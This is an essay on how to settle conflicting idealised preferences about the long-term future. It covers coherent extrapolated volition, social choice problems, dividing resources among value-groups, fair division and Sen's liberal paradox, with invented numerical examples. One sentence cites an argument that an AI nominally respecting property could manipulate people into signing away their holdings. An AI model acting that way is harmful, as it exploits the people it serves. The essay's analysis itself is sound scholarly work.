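# Parliaments, approval votes and divided futures: ways to settle conflicting preferences about the long-term future

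## What to do when idealised preferences disagree

Preference aggregation is the problem of turning many people's wishes into a single decision. Political theorists have worked on it, mostly as a question about voting, since the Marquis de Condorcet's essay of 1785. It matters to people who study artificial intelligence because a very capable AI, or a government that controls one, might be able to shape the long-term future, including the use of planets and galaxies nobody has yet reached. Somebody would have to decide whose idea of a good future the AI follows, and that choice could also cause lock-in, a state in which nobody can change an early decision.

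The best-known answer is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposes that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wish they were, to the extent that their wishes would then agree. The proposal depends heavily on that agreement. The paper discusses at length how to find it, but only briefly what to do without it. Other writers have since proposed ways to divide, bargain and vote where people still disagree.

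### Decisions and volitions

CEV starts from the gap between what people ask for and what they want. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he wrongly guesses that the diamond is there, when it is in box B. Giving him box A would respect his decision but not help him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B. Extrapolating a person's volition means using a model of their mind to work out what they would choose if they were in a better position to choose.

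In Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later reference page, Yudkowsky describes the better position as one with more knowledge of the facts, fuller consideration of the arguments, more self-knowledge, and perhaps more self-control. Self-knowledge can overturn a wish that facts about the outside world would not change. In an example from the 2004 paper, Fred resolves to kill Steve, saying that Steve hurts people, but a look inside Fred's mind shows that he simply hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to grow out of hating anyone. With less hatred he would look back on the plan with horror, so the killing is not part of his volition. The model also has to let people influence one another as they develop, since nobody grows up in isolation.

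Yudkowsky names three ways in which the calculation can become unreliable. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when the model can only assign a 30% chance to Fred wanting a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction. For example, Fred would refuse the banana if he had it and complain if he did not. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the present Fred, who might agree at once, agree only after years of education, or find the wish incomprehensible.

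An idealised preference can still be bad. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, considers an AI that follows the preferences people would have if they were rational and informed. He cites David Hume's view that someone with full information and sound means-ends reasoning could still have any goal, including harming themselves or others. Yudkowsky's procedure also includes people's wish to be better than they are, which helps only if most people have that wish. Yudkowsky thinks they do, but calls his grounds for thinking so worthless.

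### What "coherent" requires

In the 2004 paper, coherence means strong agreement between many extrapolated volitions that are clear and predictable on the point in question, with no strong disagreement from others. It increases with the number of people who agree and how firmly they hold their wishes, and decreases with the number who disagree, though muddled opponents count for less. A simple majority therefore does not decide the matter. Yudkowsky suggests that a minor, muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10%. He gives no formula for weighing the number of people against the strength of their preferences.

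On Arbital he applies the idea to people who care about animals. Few people would gain much from hurting animals in a world with a superintelligence, so a small group with a strong objection should be able to prevent this harm without having to seize control of the AI. He mentions parliamentary CEV, in which delegates for each person negotiate and vote on what the AI does, as one way to take into account how strongly people feel.

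The 2004 rules also require less agreement to keep humanity out of a narrow range of futures than to steer humanity into one. Suppose our remote future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive could follow. That would be a poor reason to fill present lives with cheesecake, but a fairly good reason to stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes.

Later in the same paper, Yudkowsky demotes these rules about coherence and influence to guesses about what a pleasant society might adopt for itself. He had come to see CEV as an "initial dynamic", a first procedure for finding out what procedure people would want in its place. He worried that if every change to the rules needed a compromise, people might never get rid of the programmers' first attempt. For a similar reason, he refused to begin by giving each individual their own wish. A collective procedure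 can decide to hand power to individuals, but individuals with separate wishes would have no joint procedure for rewriting the rules between them, so any mistake in those rules would be permanent.

Yudkowsky acknowledges that if 80% of humanity formed one coherent bloc and 20% another, the larger bloc might vote to disenfranchise the smaller. He thought it would be worse for programmers to add a bill of rights of their own, though he would allow them an off switch.

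### Where the agreement runs out

Readers of the 2004 paper often asked how the dynamic forces individual volitions to cohere, and Yudkowsky answered that it doesn't. One possible result is that humanity, in the relevant sense, does not want anything. If the extrapolation becomes too chaotic, a young AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down in an orderly way, rather than guess. Where the future depends on decisions that humanity has not yet made, it should keep the options open.

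According to the Arbital page, the AI ought to ignore places where volitions fail to cohere. For example, people agree that they do not want a runaway machine to kill them but disagree about pizza toppings, so the AI should prevent the killing and not interfere with the toppings. If volitions did not seem to cohere anywhere, Yudkowsky would suspect a problem with the definition of "volition" before he suspected a problem with humanity.

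He adds a rule for cases where the AI has to act. If two people ask for juice and you can bring only one kind, the rule is to bring one that both like. If there isn't one, about the most helpful thing anyone can do is find a kind that one of them likes and the other is "meh" about, and "flip a coin or something to decide who wins".

These answers work better for pizza and juice than for a galaxy. People who disagree about toppings can each eat their own. But a commenter on the Arbital page objects that many people have preferences about the world at large, and that these are almost bound to conflict because satisfying any of them takes resources. If some people want distant space settled and others want it untouched, an AI that stays out of the dispute isn't neutral, because it lets either the second group or whoever launches first get their way. The juice rule also assumes that somebody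 is indifferent and ignores how many people are on each side, and a coin toss that is fair enough for a drink seems reckless when it decides everything at once.

How much this matters depends on how much disagreement would survive extrapolation. Yudkowsky had some reasons for optimism. Many quarrels rest on factual mistakes or poor reasoning, which extrapolation would clear up. Hatreds also tend to cancel out across a population, while goodwill adds up. In his example, the Israelis and Palestinians hate each other, but Gandhi loves everyone.

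*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, is much less hopeful. It compares present-day moral agreement to two people who have each walked ten metres from the same spot. They are close together because they have not gone far, but a slight difference in direction would leave them far apart after a hundred miles. Much of today's agreement concerns things like health and wealth, which are useful for almost any aim. Someone who thinks only pleasant experience matters and someone who thinks only satisfied preferences matter will both vote for hospitals, but their plans would diverge if each had the technology to build exactly the lives they value.

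Two people could both become classical utilitarians, who want to maximise total happiness, and still disagree about which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. Forethought calls these questions "free parameters", and sees no reason why people reflecting separately should settle them all the same way unless there are objective moral facts to find. Even if people found such facts, they might not care to act on them. A single person's reflection may also have no unique endpoint. Joe Carlsmith's essay *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) includes this indeterminacy among the problems for any view that bases what someone should value on an idealised version of that person.

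None of this is experimental evidence, and nobody has extrapolated anyone's preferences. But the pessimistic case needs weaker assumptions than the optimistic one. Yudkowsky's examples make it plausible that people would agree on preventing disasters. For disagreement to be unimportant, they would also have to agree on what to do with everything left over, where their preferences are free to differ.

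### Baum's three decisions

One attraction of CEV is that even people who disagree a good deal can accept it before anyone knows what it will recommend. Arbital compares this to two honest scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Neither would let the other program an AI with the wrong figure, and neither wants to average the two figures, but they can agree on an AI that weighs the evidence by sound rules. In the same way, people with opposed values might agree to consult everybody's extrapolated volition.

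The comparison works if there is one method to agree on. Baum (2017), in *Social choice ethics in artificial intelligence*, argues that there is no such method for values. Society has many aggregate views, rather than a single one for an AI to discover, depending on how one combines people's views. The AI's designers must make three decisions before they can combine them.

*Standing* is the question of whose views count, whether those of living adults only or also those of children, future generations, animals and AIs.

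*Measurement* is the question of how to find out what each of them thinks. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how people weigh future gains and losses against present ones. The estimated discount rates ran from minus 6% (caring more about the future than the present) to infinity (not caring about the future at all), and much of the variation seems to come from the method of measurement. Similarly, if an environmentalist drives fast, a self-driving car that learns from her driving will speed, but one that learns from a questionnaire will save energy.

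Idealising her views still leaves the designers to decide whether she should reflect alone or with others, and for how long. Baum doubts that the result is always an improvement. He mentions the philosopher David Benatar, whose careful reasoning led him to conclude that people should not have children and that humanity should therefore die out. Baum presumes that Benatar did not want this before he considered the question. Baum leaves open whether this single case is typical.

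*Aggregation* is the question of how to combine the views. A classic difficulty is Condorcet's paradox. Suppose three voters rank three options as follows.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter X | A | B | C |
| Voter Y | B | C | A |
| Voter Z | C | A | B |

A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. The group has no favourite, although each voter's preferences are consistent. Arbital discusses the same circle in one person, who prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms and mushrooms to onions. It suggests offering all three toppings at once to see which the person takes. Offering the three voters every option at once would not produce a group favourite, because each has a different first choice.

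One remedy is to weight preferences by how strongly people hold them, and Baum reads Yudkowsky's remark about the 60% and the 10% as hinting at this. It requires measuring how strong each preference is, not only how it ranks, and comparing that strength between people. Some people also hold values they refuse to trade against anything. If two such people disagree, an AI may find two infinitely strong, opposing preferences, and it can proceed only by misrepresenting at least one of them.

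Baum says that even a very clever AI could not settle all this for itself, because the decisions concern how the AI would settle things. A procedure can revise its own membership, but the original members decide whether it does. Women in the United States, for example, first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them. Yudkowsky designed CEV to rewrite itself, which looks like a reply, but he had already granted most of Baum's point in 2004. He wrote then that different reasonable starting points might lead to different stable results, each best by its own standard, and he was content with that so long as all of them were nice places to live. Baum thinks the differences could be enormous, and it is hard to disagree with him on a question like whether future generations count.

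Baum acknowledges that the method of aggregation makes no difference where measurement finds consensus. He also accepts that consulting society reduces how far designers impose their own views, though it cannot prevent this entirely. But he argues that designers cannot escape the choice. Gabriel reaches a compatible position from political philosophy. He sees the task as finding fair principles that people with different and reasonable moral beliefs could endorse, rather than identifying the one true moral theory. A method for handling disagreement therefore needs its own defence, and the simplest way to compare methods is to run them on the same case.

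### Settlers, Expanders and Preservers

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that people's preferences have been extrapolated as far as possible and humanity still falls into three value-groups. A value-group is a set of people whose considered preferences about the long-term future are close enough for one representative to speak for them all.

Settlers, 55% of the population, want human-scale communities. Expanders, 30%, want as much wellbeing as the available matter can support. Preservers, 15%, want space left untouched. Of the four possible futures, S, E and P are the favourites of the Settlers, Expanders and Preservers respectively, and M is a mixed settlement with some room for each. The table gives the utility of each future to each group, which measures how well the future satisfies the group's preferences, from 0 for the group's worst future to 1 for its favourite.

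| | S | E | P | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers (55%) | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Expanders (30%) | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Preservers (15%) | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |

Lotteries define the utilities between 0 and 1. A lottery is a plan that leads to different futures with known probabilities, and its utility is the probability-weighted average of their utilities. The Settlers' 0.9 for M means they would be equally content with M for certain or a lottery with a 90% chance of S and a 10% chance of E. The Expanders' 0.5 for M means they would be equally content with M for certain or a coin toss between E and P.

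In a majority vote, S beats E by 70 to 30, because the Preservers side with the Settlers. It also beats P by 85 to 15 and M by 55 to 45. There is no Condorcet cycle and S is the clear winner, but it is rather a bad choice. Moving from S to M would lower the Settlers' score by only 0.1, while raising the Expanders' from 0.2 to 0.5 and the Preservers' from 0.2 to 0.6. The ballots recorded which future each voter preferred but not by how much, so the majority's slight preference outweighed the much larger preferences on the other side.

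Each group's scale runs from its own worst future to its own best, so the table shows only that the Settlers would give up a tenth of their range and the Preservers would gain four tenths of theirs. It does not show that the Settlers' loss matters less than the Preservers' gain. This is Baum's problem of comparison again, and anyone who wants to choose M because the gains exceed the losses has to answer it.

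A less demanding test is to look for a Pareto improvement, a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off, by their own preferences. None of the four futures is a Pareto improvement on any other. M, for example, is slightly worse than S for the Settlers. The test becomes useful once the groups can measure their gains and losses against a baseline, the outcome that follows if they fail to agree. If failure means a vote that the Settlers will win, the baseline is S and they have no reason of their own to accept M. If failure means a coin toss between S and P, the baseline is worth 0.8 to the Settlers, 0.1 to the Expanders and 0.6 to the Preservers. M gives them 0.9, 0.5 and 0.6 respectively, so it is now a Pareto improvement, even though nobody's values have changed.

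The proposals for improving on majority voting take three forms. The first is to give each group a share of the future to use as it prefers. The second is to have delegates for the groups bargain and vote in something like a parliament. The third is approval voting, in which each voter marks every whole future as acceptable or not, and the marks decide the outcome.

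## Giving each group its own share of the future

If no single future suits everyone, people could divide the future among groups instead of choosing one for all. Someone first sets the size of each group's share, and each group then decides on its own what to do with it. Afterwards, groups can trade parts of their shares for things they value more.

In the example, shares could be proportional to population. The Settlers would get 55% of the reachable resources for their communities, the Expanders would fill their 30% with as much wellbeing as it could hold, and the Preservers would leave their 15% alone. Human-scale communities are unlikely to need half the galaxies in reach, so the Settlers would have plenty to trade.

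### Nozick's utopia of utopias

The idea is older than its application to AI. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) argues that no single society could be best for everybody. He lists several dozen people, including Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Yogi Berra and the Buddha, and asks whether one kind of life is best for all of them. His utopia is a framework in which people form whatever communities they like, as long as nobody forces anyone else to join.

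Bader, in *The framework for utopia*, reconstructs the thought experiment behind this approach. In it, everyone can create a world, inhabitants included, by imagining it. The inhabitants have the same power and can leave for worlds of their own. A world is stable if none of its inhabitants can imagine another that they would rather live in and that they believe would also be stable. A stable world is therefore the best one for everybody in it, by their own standards. People with different ideas of the best world can each have a stable world only if they live in separate ones.

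In real life, communities take the place of imagined worlds. People try them out, change them or leave, and a community that can't keep its members disappears. Nozick calls this a filter device and prefers it to designing a perfect society, because people are too complicated to plan for. A minimal state stands above the communities and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, only protects rights to life, liberty, property and contract. So Nozick divides people among communities rather than resources among groups. The state doesn't hand out equal amounts of property, and a new community starts with whatever its members own.

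Bader points out that, unlike imagined worlds, real communities are hard to move between, so people may stay somewhere they dislike. Real communities also affect one another, and one may coerce another. Stability is a sign of contentment only where people can move freely and nobody forces them to stay.

Even then, the framework can satisfy only some kinds of preference. In principle, it can satisfy everyone's preferences about their own community at once. But other-regarding preferences, which concern other people or other groups' parts of the future, may be impossible to satisfy without frustrating somebody else. People who want to force their way of life on everyone, for example, can set the rules in their own community but not in others. Bader finds Nozick's arguments for the minimal state inadequate overall, but this limit would apply to any scheme of separate communities.

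Free movement has its own risks. *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia* (Ramsahoye, 2026) revisits Nozick's framework with very capable AI in mind. If borders are open and most cultures are weak, a single expansionist culture could absorb the rest. Closing borders would trap people in bad communities, and a bad community's government might use AI to design members who never want to leave. Such a community would pass Nozick's test despite being bad, because it is perfectly stable when its members are made to like it. In his thought experiment, Nozick forbids people to specify the preferences of the inhabitants they imagine, but in a real framework somebody would have to enforce that ban.

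### A universe for each person

*Personal Universes* (Yampolskiy, 2019) proposes to avoid combining people's values by giving each person an "individual simulated universe". It assumes that researchers have already found a way to learn what each person values. A superintelligent AI would run each universe and keep adjusting it to what its owner would want on reflection. Nobody inside could tell the simulation from reality. The owner could be a king or a slave, undo regretted actions, and visit other people's universes. Two people could also share a universe if they found a set of values they both accepted, but it would fit each of them less closely, so Yampolskiy gives them a "divorce" option.

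Yampolskiy claims that this is strictly better for everyone except people who want others to get less of what they value. That seems too strong. The Preservers wish nobody harm, but a private simulation of an empty cosmos would not stop others from building on the real one, and the computers that run everyone's universes need matter and energy. The Expanders want as much wellbeing as possible, but he allows for simulated inhabitants that are philosophical zombies, which behave like people but feel nothing. In a universe where all the simulated inhabitants were zombies, only the person it was made for could be happy.

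The problem of combining values also arises outside the simulations, because Yampolskiy acknowledges that a superintelligence would have to act as an operating system for the real world and allocate resources between universes. He is not very worried about scarcity, citing the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that our galactic supercluster has enough energy for trillions of universes. That estimate is less reassuring for people who want as many good universes as possible than for those who want only one each.

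Roko (2024) proposes a similar design with more rules in *The ELYSIUM Proposal*. An AI advocate works out each person's extrapolated volition and builds a utopia to match. People control places that do not overlap, and they can pool their resources to live together. Baseline rules forbid "unwanted torture, even if the torturer enjoys it" and using a utopia as a weapon. Roko thinks most conflicts could be turned into a fairly easy negotiation over who gets how many resources. A commenter on the proposal doubts there would be any bargaining, since a superintelligence could simply impose equal computing budgets.

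Roko worried that people would haggle over rights in each other's utopias, and added two mechanisms in discussion. One is a "cosmic block", which lets people prevent other utopias from knowing anything about them beyond the results of specified tests, such as whether torture is going on. The other is a veto that requires giving up resources. If Ann spends some of her computing resources on something Bob hates, Bob can stop it by surrendering the same amount, and both lose what they put in. Since this leaves both with fewer resources, they have a strong reason to negotiate first. But the amount Bob must surrender doesn't depend on how much he needs the resources, so anyone with far more than they can use could veto other people's projects with almost no sacrifice.

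### When division beats a coin toss

The benefit of dividing resources depends on how each group's satisfaction grows with its share. A small amount of resources almost completely satisfies a saturating preference, while satisfaction of a linear preference grows in proportion to the resources used. Suppose that a group with a fraction *x* of all available resources has utility 1 − e^(−500*x*) if its preference is saturating and *x* if its preference is linear, where 500 is only an illustrative number.

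| Share of all resources | Saturating group | Linear group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.393 | 0.001 |
| 0.5% | 0.918 | 0.005 |
| 1% | 0.993 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 1.000 | 0.50 |
| 99% | 1.000 | 0.99 |

If the saturating group gets 1% of the future and the linear group gets 99%, their utilities are about 0.993 and 0.99. A coin toss for everything would give each an expected utility of 0.5, so division nearly doubles the result for both. Two saturating groups do even better, since each gets practically everything it wants from half of the future.

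Two linear groups that split the resources evenly get a utility of 0.5 each, and a coin toss for all the resources would also give each 0.5 in expectation. Because preferences over lotteries define these utilities, a linear group is indifferent between half of everything for certain and an even chance of all of it. A bystander might still prefer the split because it can't leave either group with nothing. Division is worse than the coin toss for a group whose satisfaction rises faster than its share. If its utility is *x*², half the resources are worth 0.25 to it and the coin toss is worth 0.5. Someone who cares about having one unbroken wilderness might have preferences like this.

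This example assumes that the Settlers have saturating values, the other two groups have linear values, and each group values only what happens inside its own share. The scale now runs from 0 for no resources to 1 for all of them, so these figures can't be compared with the earlier table. One alternative to division is a random-dictator lottery, which picks each group's favourite future with a probability equal to that group's share of the votes.

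| | Settlers | Expanders | Preservers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-dictator lottery | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Shares by population | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| After the Settlers give up 54% | 0.993 | 0.66 | 0.33 |

Division by population helps only the Settlers and leaves the Expanders and Preservers exactly where the lottery would have left them. Those two groups gain only when the Settlers keep 1% and give up the rest, which in this example is split between them two to one. Most of the benefit to linear groups therefore comes from exchange. The Settlers would lose very little by giving away half the universe, but they would probably still want something in return.

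### Near and far

*Stratified Utopia* (October 2025) distinguishes "mundane" values, such as raising children, going to parties and being admired by one's peers, from "exotic" ones, such as maximising total wellbeing. Mundane values concern physical things in the near future and close to home, and can be fully satisfied with resources on a human scale. More resources always help to satisfy exotic values, wherever those resources are, and even simulations in the remote future count. Many people hold both kinds. The proposal divides space into concentric shells, giving Earth and its surroundings to mundane values and distant galaxies to exotic ones. The innermost shell is our world without factory farming or extreme poverty. Further out come longer lives, then virtual worlds, and finally matter arranged to produce as much value as possible, perhaps with no minds in it.

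A numerical example in the essay shows why people would agree to this. A mundane group values all the near resources at 100 and all the far ones at 1, and an exotic group does the reverse. If each group has half of both, each has a utility of 50.5. If they trade so that the mundane group has everything near and the exotic group everything far, each has 100. The standard bargaining solutions produce the same division. Both utilities are linear, so the gain comes purely from the groups' different preferences. The discouraging result for two linear groups therefore applies only when they want the same resources.

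The mundane share could be tiny. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* counts about 4 billion galaxies that we could reach and colonise, so 1% is 40 million. *Stratified Utopia* quotes a more lopsided division by the philosopher William MacAskill, in which people with commonsense values keep the Milky Way and total utilitarians take every other accessible galaxy. The constant in the saturating formula would have to be about 18 billion instead of 500 for one galaxy in 4 billion to give a utility of 0.99. A constant that large isn't absurd for people who want a decent life on or near Earth.

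The essay nevertheless gives this outcome only about a 5% chance. It gets that figure by multiplying the chances of four premises: that resources go to whoever values them most (75%), that mundane and exotic values then have comparable influence (50%), that they still want different resources by then (45%), and that the allocation lasts (30%). In the comments, its author widened the estimate to between 5% and 10%, and accepted a reader's complaint that the essay had started from an attractive future and looked for arguments that led to it. Unless each percentage already assumes the earlier premises, the multiplication treats the premises as independent. They may well not be, because people fixing their values early would make both of the last two more likely.

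The evidence that mundane values don't compete for distant galaxies is mostly introspective. The author imagines learning that the universe is ten times larger, and finds that the part of them that enjoys weekend parties doesn't care. But people think about galaxies in the abstract, and might respond differently if they were actually offered one. Some mundane aims also depend on having more than other people. If I want to be richer than you, I may want your galaxy even if I have little use for it. The author replies that status depends more on price than on size, so a plot on Earth would impress people more than a remote star system, and that both sides would gain from agreeing not to race. This is plausible for neighbours, but less so for someone who has told an AI to make as much money as possible and set no other limit.

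I find it harder to be confident that the difference would survive reflection.

The essay lists several things that could change people's minds. They might learn physics that gives no special place to "here" and "now", or come to care about AIs and simulated people after living alongside them. Competition might also favour those who plan for the distant future. But someone whose main concern is protecting their family may refuse any process of reflection that would weaken that concern, and a very early division could come before anybody's values had changed much.

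But an early division is a problem for anyone who came to this proposal from CEV. If mundane values would become exotic on reflection, a division that keeps them mundane follows what people want now rather than their extrapolated volition. If the groups reflect first, they may end up competing for the same galaxies. The proposal works best if people would still want a home near Earth however long they reflected.

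Persistence is rated the least likely of the four. An AI that can make binding commitments might hold everyone to the original agreement, and galaxies may be easier to defend than to capture. But if attack is easier than defence, or if one side's values change, the agreement may not last for billions of years.

### How large should the shares be?

Equal shares per person are the obvious starting point, and they have the advantage of not depending on how people are divided into groups. But they require a rule about who counts as a person. Yampolskiy suggests that emulations of someone at different ages could each have their own universe. If each emulation also had a full share, people could enlarge their claims by copying themselves.

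Equal shares per group protect small groups, but give each Preserver nearly four times as much as each Settler. They also reward groups for splitting. If the Preservers split in two over a point of doctrine, there would be four groups with a quarter each, and the two Preserver groups would together hold half of everything.

Each group's share could also depend on how much power it already has, which is roughly what a market or a war would produce. *Stratified Utopia* notes that people with exotic values are overrepresented among the wealthy and among those who influence AI. The last row of this table uses invented figures for such a case.

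| Rule | Settlers | Expanders | Preservers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal per person | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| Equal per group | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| By existing power | 20% | 75% | 5% |

The Settlers' utility is almost 1 in every row, so the choice of rule affects them mainly through what they have left to trade. The choice matters a great deal to the two linear groups, because their utilities equal their shares.

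Existing property may not be a secure basis for shares. *On Owning Galaxies* argues that even an AI that nominally respected property rights could find a legally binding way to get people to sign everything away. A commenter on the piece agrees that property rights might not survive, but thinks there is a strong possibility that AI will follow its developer's specification in the spirit the company intended. In that case nothing would make it redistribute all wealth, and today's holdings could matter a lot.

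Fair division theory has two standards for judging the results. A division among *n* equal claimants is proportional if each gets at least 1/*n* of the total value, by their own valuation. It is envy-free if nobody would rather have someone else's share. For groups of different sizes, the natural adjustment is to compare shares per member. Equal shares per person then meet both standards if all resources are alike, but equal shares per group leave every Settler envying the Preservers.

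The swap of near for far resources does well by both standards. Each group values its own share at 100 and the other's at 1, so neither would change places. Under the division into 1% and 99%, the saturating group gets a utility of 0.993 from its own share and would get 1.000 from the larger one, so strictly speaking it envies the other group, though hardly enough to matter. Neither standard guarantees that people get much of what they want. Two linear groups with half the resources each meet both standards with a utility of only 0.5, and destroying all the resources would also leave no envy.

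*Stratified Utopia* defends the 99/1 split by arguing that neither side makes an unreasonable sacrifice, but acknowledges some discomfort with one value system taking nearly all the stars. It responds that counting stars is a poor way to measure what a share is worth, much like valuing goods by the labour used to make them. This is convincing as long as the smaller party knew what it was giving up when it agreed to the exchange.

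### Simulated homes and distant galaxies

Many people would not want a simulated share, however good it was. Nozick himself gave the classic argument earlier in the same book. He imagines an experience machine that could give people any experiences they liked, and argues that most of us would have reasons not to plug in for life. He says we want to do certain things, not only experience doing them. We also want to be a certain kind of person and to have contact with a reality that people did not make.

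Yampolskiy suggests that users might forget they are in a simulation, which would spare them the feeling that nothing around them is real. But forgetting would not satisfy someone who wants their children to be the actual children they have now, and who would object to the plan if they heard about it beforehand. Yampolskiy accepts that the effects of living in a "fake" world need more study.

A commenter on *The ELYSIUM Proposal* takes the opposite view, that "virtual is strictly better" once superintelligence exists, because nobody would want the laws of physics to constrain their utopia. The commenter also doubts that people would choose to spend much time with ordinary humans when they could have companions made for them, but offers little evidence for either prediction about what people would want after extrapolation. Plenty of people would regard a custom-made friend as a poor substitute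 for an old one, and it isn't clear that this is a mistake more knowledge would correct.

It would be simpler to let people choose, with physical space for those who want it and computing power for those who don't. If the first group has saturating preferences, the second group gives up very little. But location can cause conflict even when there is plenty of room. A reader of *Stratified Utopia* asked whether people who wanted to live forever or have a mechanical body would have to leave Earth. The author thought they might, unless their neighbours didn't mind living near them. Everyone could instead keep a traditional human life on Earth while millions of copies of them lived differently in space. This would help only if people regarded a copy's life as their own.

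The essay also proposes "firewalls" that keep people in the inner shells from learning about the outer ones, so that ordinary life does not come to seem trivial. This fits poorly with Nozick's framework, because people cannot choose to move to a place they have never heard of. The author recognises the injustice and suggests moving people outwards when they die, if they would endorse this on reflection.

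Some places can't be copied or exchanged. Religious attachments to Jerusalem, Mecca or the Ganges are to those particular places, and the essay accepts that a simulation or an equivalent site would not satisfy them. It gives the example of the Temple Mount, where some people would mourn if the Third Temple were never built and others would mourn if the al-Aqsa Mosque were destroyed to make way for it. Having four billion galaxies to share does not make this disagreement easier to settle, because both groups care about the same site.

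## When one group's future matters to another

The two sides in the Temple Mount dispute want the same ground. Groups can also conflict when they agree on who owns what. In the calculations so far, each group values only what happens inside its own share, but many people also care about what happens outside theirs. The Preservers would probably hate to see the Expanders fill 30% of the reachable galaxies with machinery, even if their own 15% stayed empty.

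### How separate futures interfere

A claim on a particular place is the easiest kind of interference to recognise. It is probably uncommon, since people will accept an equally good substitute for most things. When they won't accept a substitute, the groups have to take turns, live together or let one side lose.

One group could also affect another physically, by launching weapons or self-copying probes, or by enclosing its own stars and darkening a neighbour's sky. Distance weakens most of these effects, but ideas spread easily even between distant groups. Information therefore raises the same dilemma as borders, where openness invites a takeover and closure traps people. In a passage he contributed to Ramsahoye's article, Aaron Aggarwal calls this dilemma the "symmetry problem" and leaves open whether a barrier could be selective enough to avoid both dangers.

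People can object morally to another group's future even if the two groups never interact. A reader of *Stratified Utopia* described one person who sees the natural world as a hell of suffering and another who would experience a fully AI-managed environment as torture. The essay's author replied that people who worry about suffering in nature usually care about scale, and so would be far more interested in distant galaxies than in Earth. That may settle who gets Earth, but someone who cares about the scale of suffering would object even more to a wilderness the size of a galaxy.

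Finally, outsiders may worry about people inside a share who never chose to be there, such as children and artificially created minds. Unlike the Preservers' complaint about machinery, this worry concerns possible victims with interests of their own. A remedy could make outsiders feel better without helping those victims.

### Sen's theorem

Economists have studied a small version of this problem for more than fifty years. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, starts from the common complaint that majority voting is illiberal. For example, if you want pink walls, society should let you have them even if most people would prefer your walls white. Sen proved that even a tiny amount of this kind of liberty can conflict with the Pareto principle, which hardly anyone disputes and which says that if everyone prefers one option to another, society should too.

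He considers rules that rank options for a whole society, and sets three conditions:

- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule must work whatever preferences people have.
- *The Pareto principle*: if everyone prefers one option to another, the rule must rank it higher.
- *Minimal liberalism*: at least two people must each have some pair of options that they alone can rank for society.

No rule can satisfy all three. Sen's example has two people, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*.

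| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Prude finds the book indecent but would rather read it than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would enjoy reading it, but would enjoy Prude's discomfort more. Suppose each may decide whether to read the book when the alternative is that nobody does. Lewd would choose to read it, so "Lewd reads it" ranks above "nobody reads it". Prude would choose not to, so "nobody reads it" ranks above "Prude reads it". Together, these rankings place "Lewd reads it" above "Prude reads it". But both of them prefer "Prude reads it" to "Lewd reads it", so under the Pareto principle the order should be reversed. The ranking is circular, as in Condorcet's paradox, even though there was no majority vote.

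Control over a share of the future is a much larger version of the right to choose your own reading. Suppose a designer promises every group control of its share, and also promises never to produce an outcome if everybody would prefer another available one. The theorem shows that, for some sets of preferences, the designer must break one of those promises. This conflict comes from preferences about other people's protected choices, which economists sometimes call nosy. Groups that care only about their own shares have no such preferences, so dividing the future does not always lead to this conflict.

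One way out is to define liberty more narrowly. Claude Hillinger and Victoria Lapham argued that liberalism makes no general presumption in favour of free choice when the choice affects other people's welfare. Sen (1971) replied that this would protect a person's freedom only while nobody objected to its use, and that liberalism would then be an "empty box" that didn't cover privacy or minority rights. Under this definition, a group in a divided future would lose its right to run its own share as soon as anyone disapproved, even someone a billion light years away.

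Richer accounts of freedom have the same difficulty. The philosopher Philip Pettit's republican account treats freedom as protection from other people's arbitrary power. List (2004), in *The impossibility of a Paretian republican*, argues that this account is formally so similar to minimal liberalism that a version of the paradox applies to it. Mapping Ignorance reports a proof by the philosopher Hun Chung that the conflict can still arise when a theory allows for people who describe the same events differently, a change some theorists had hoped would soften it.

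### How much objection a division can survive

Suppose two groups each have a utility equal to the share they use themselves minus *c* times the share the other group uses. Here *c* measures how much a group minds the other's activities. At *c* = 0 it doesn't care, and at *c* = 1 it dislikes the other group's use of a galaxy as much as it values using one itself. An even split gives each group 0.5 − 0.5*c*.

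| *c* | Even split | Coin toss for everything | Unused universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0 |

When *c* is greater than 1, both groups would prefer an unused universe to the division. Yet each group is better off using its own share than leaving it idle, whatever the other does. So if each controls its own share, both will use their shares and, as in Sen's example of the book, end up with a result they both like less than the alternative, which here is an unused universe.

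A fairly mild dislike of everyone else's projects is enough to make a small group wish that nobody had colonised anything. A group with a share *s* has a utility of *s* − *c*(1 − *s*), which is above zero only if *c* is less than *s*/(1 − *s*). This limit is about 0.43 for a group with 30% of the universe and about 0.18 for a group with 15%.

Objections also make trade harder. In the earlier example, going from half of the universe to 1% lowered a saturating group's utility by only about 0.007. If the same group objects slightly to the linear group's activities (*c* = 0.1), giving the linear group that 49% lowers its own utility by another 0.049, which makes the total loss about eight times as large.

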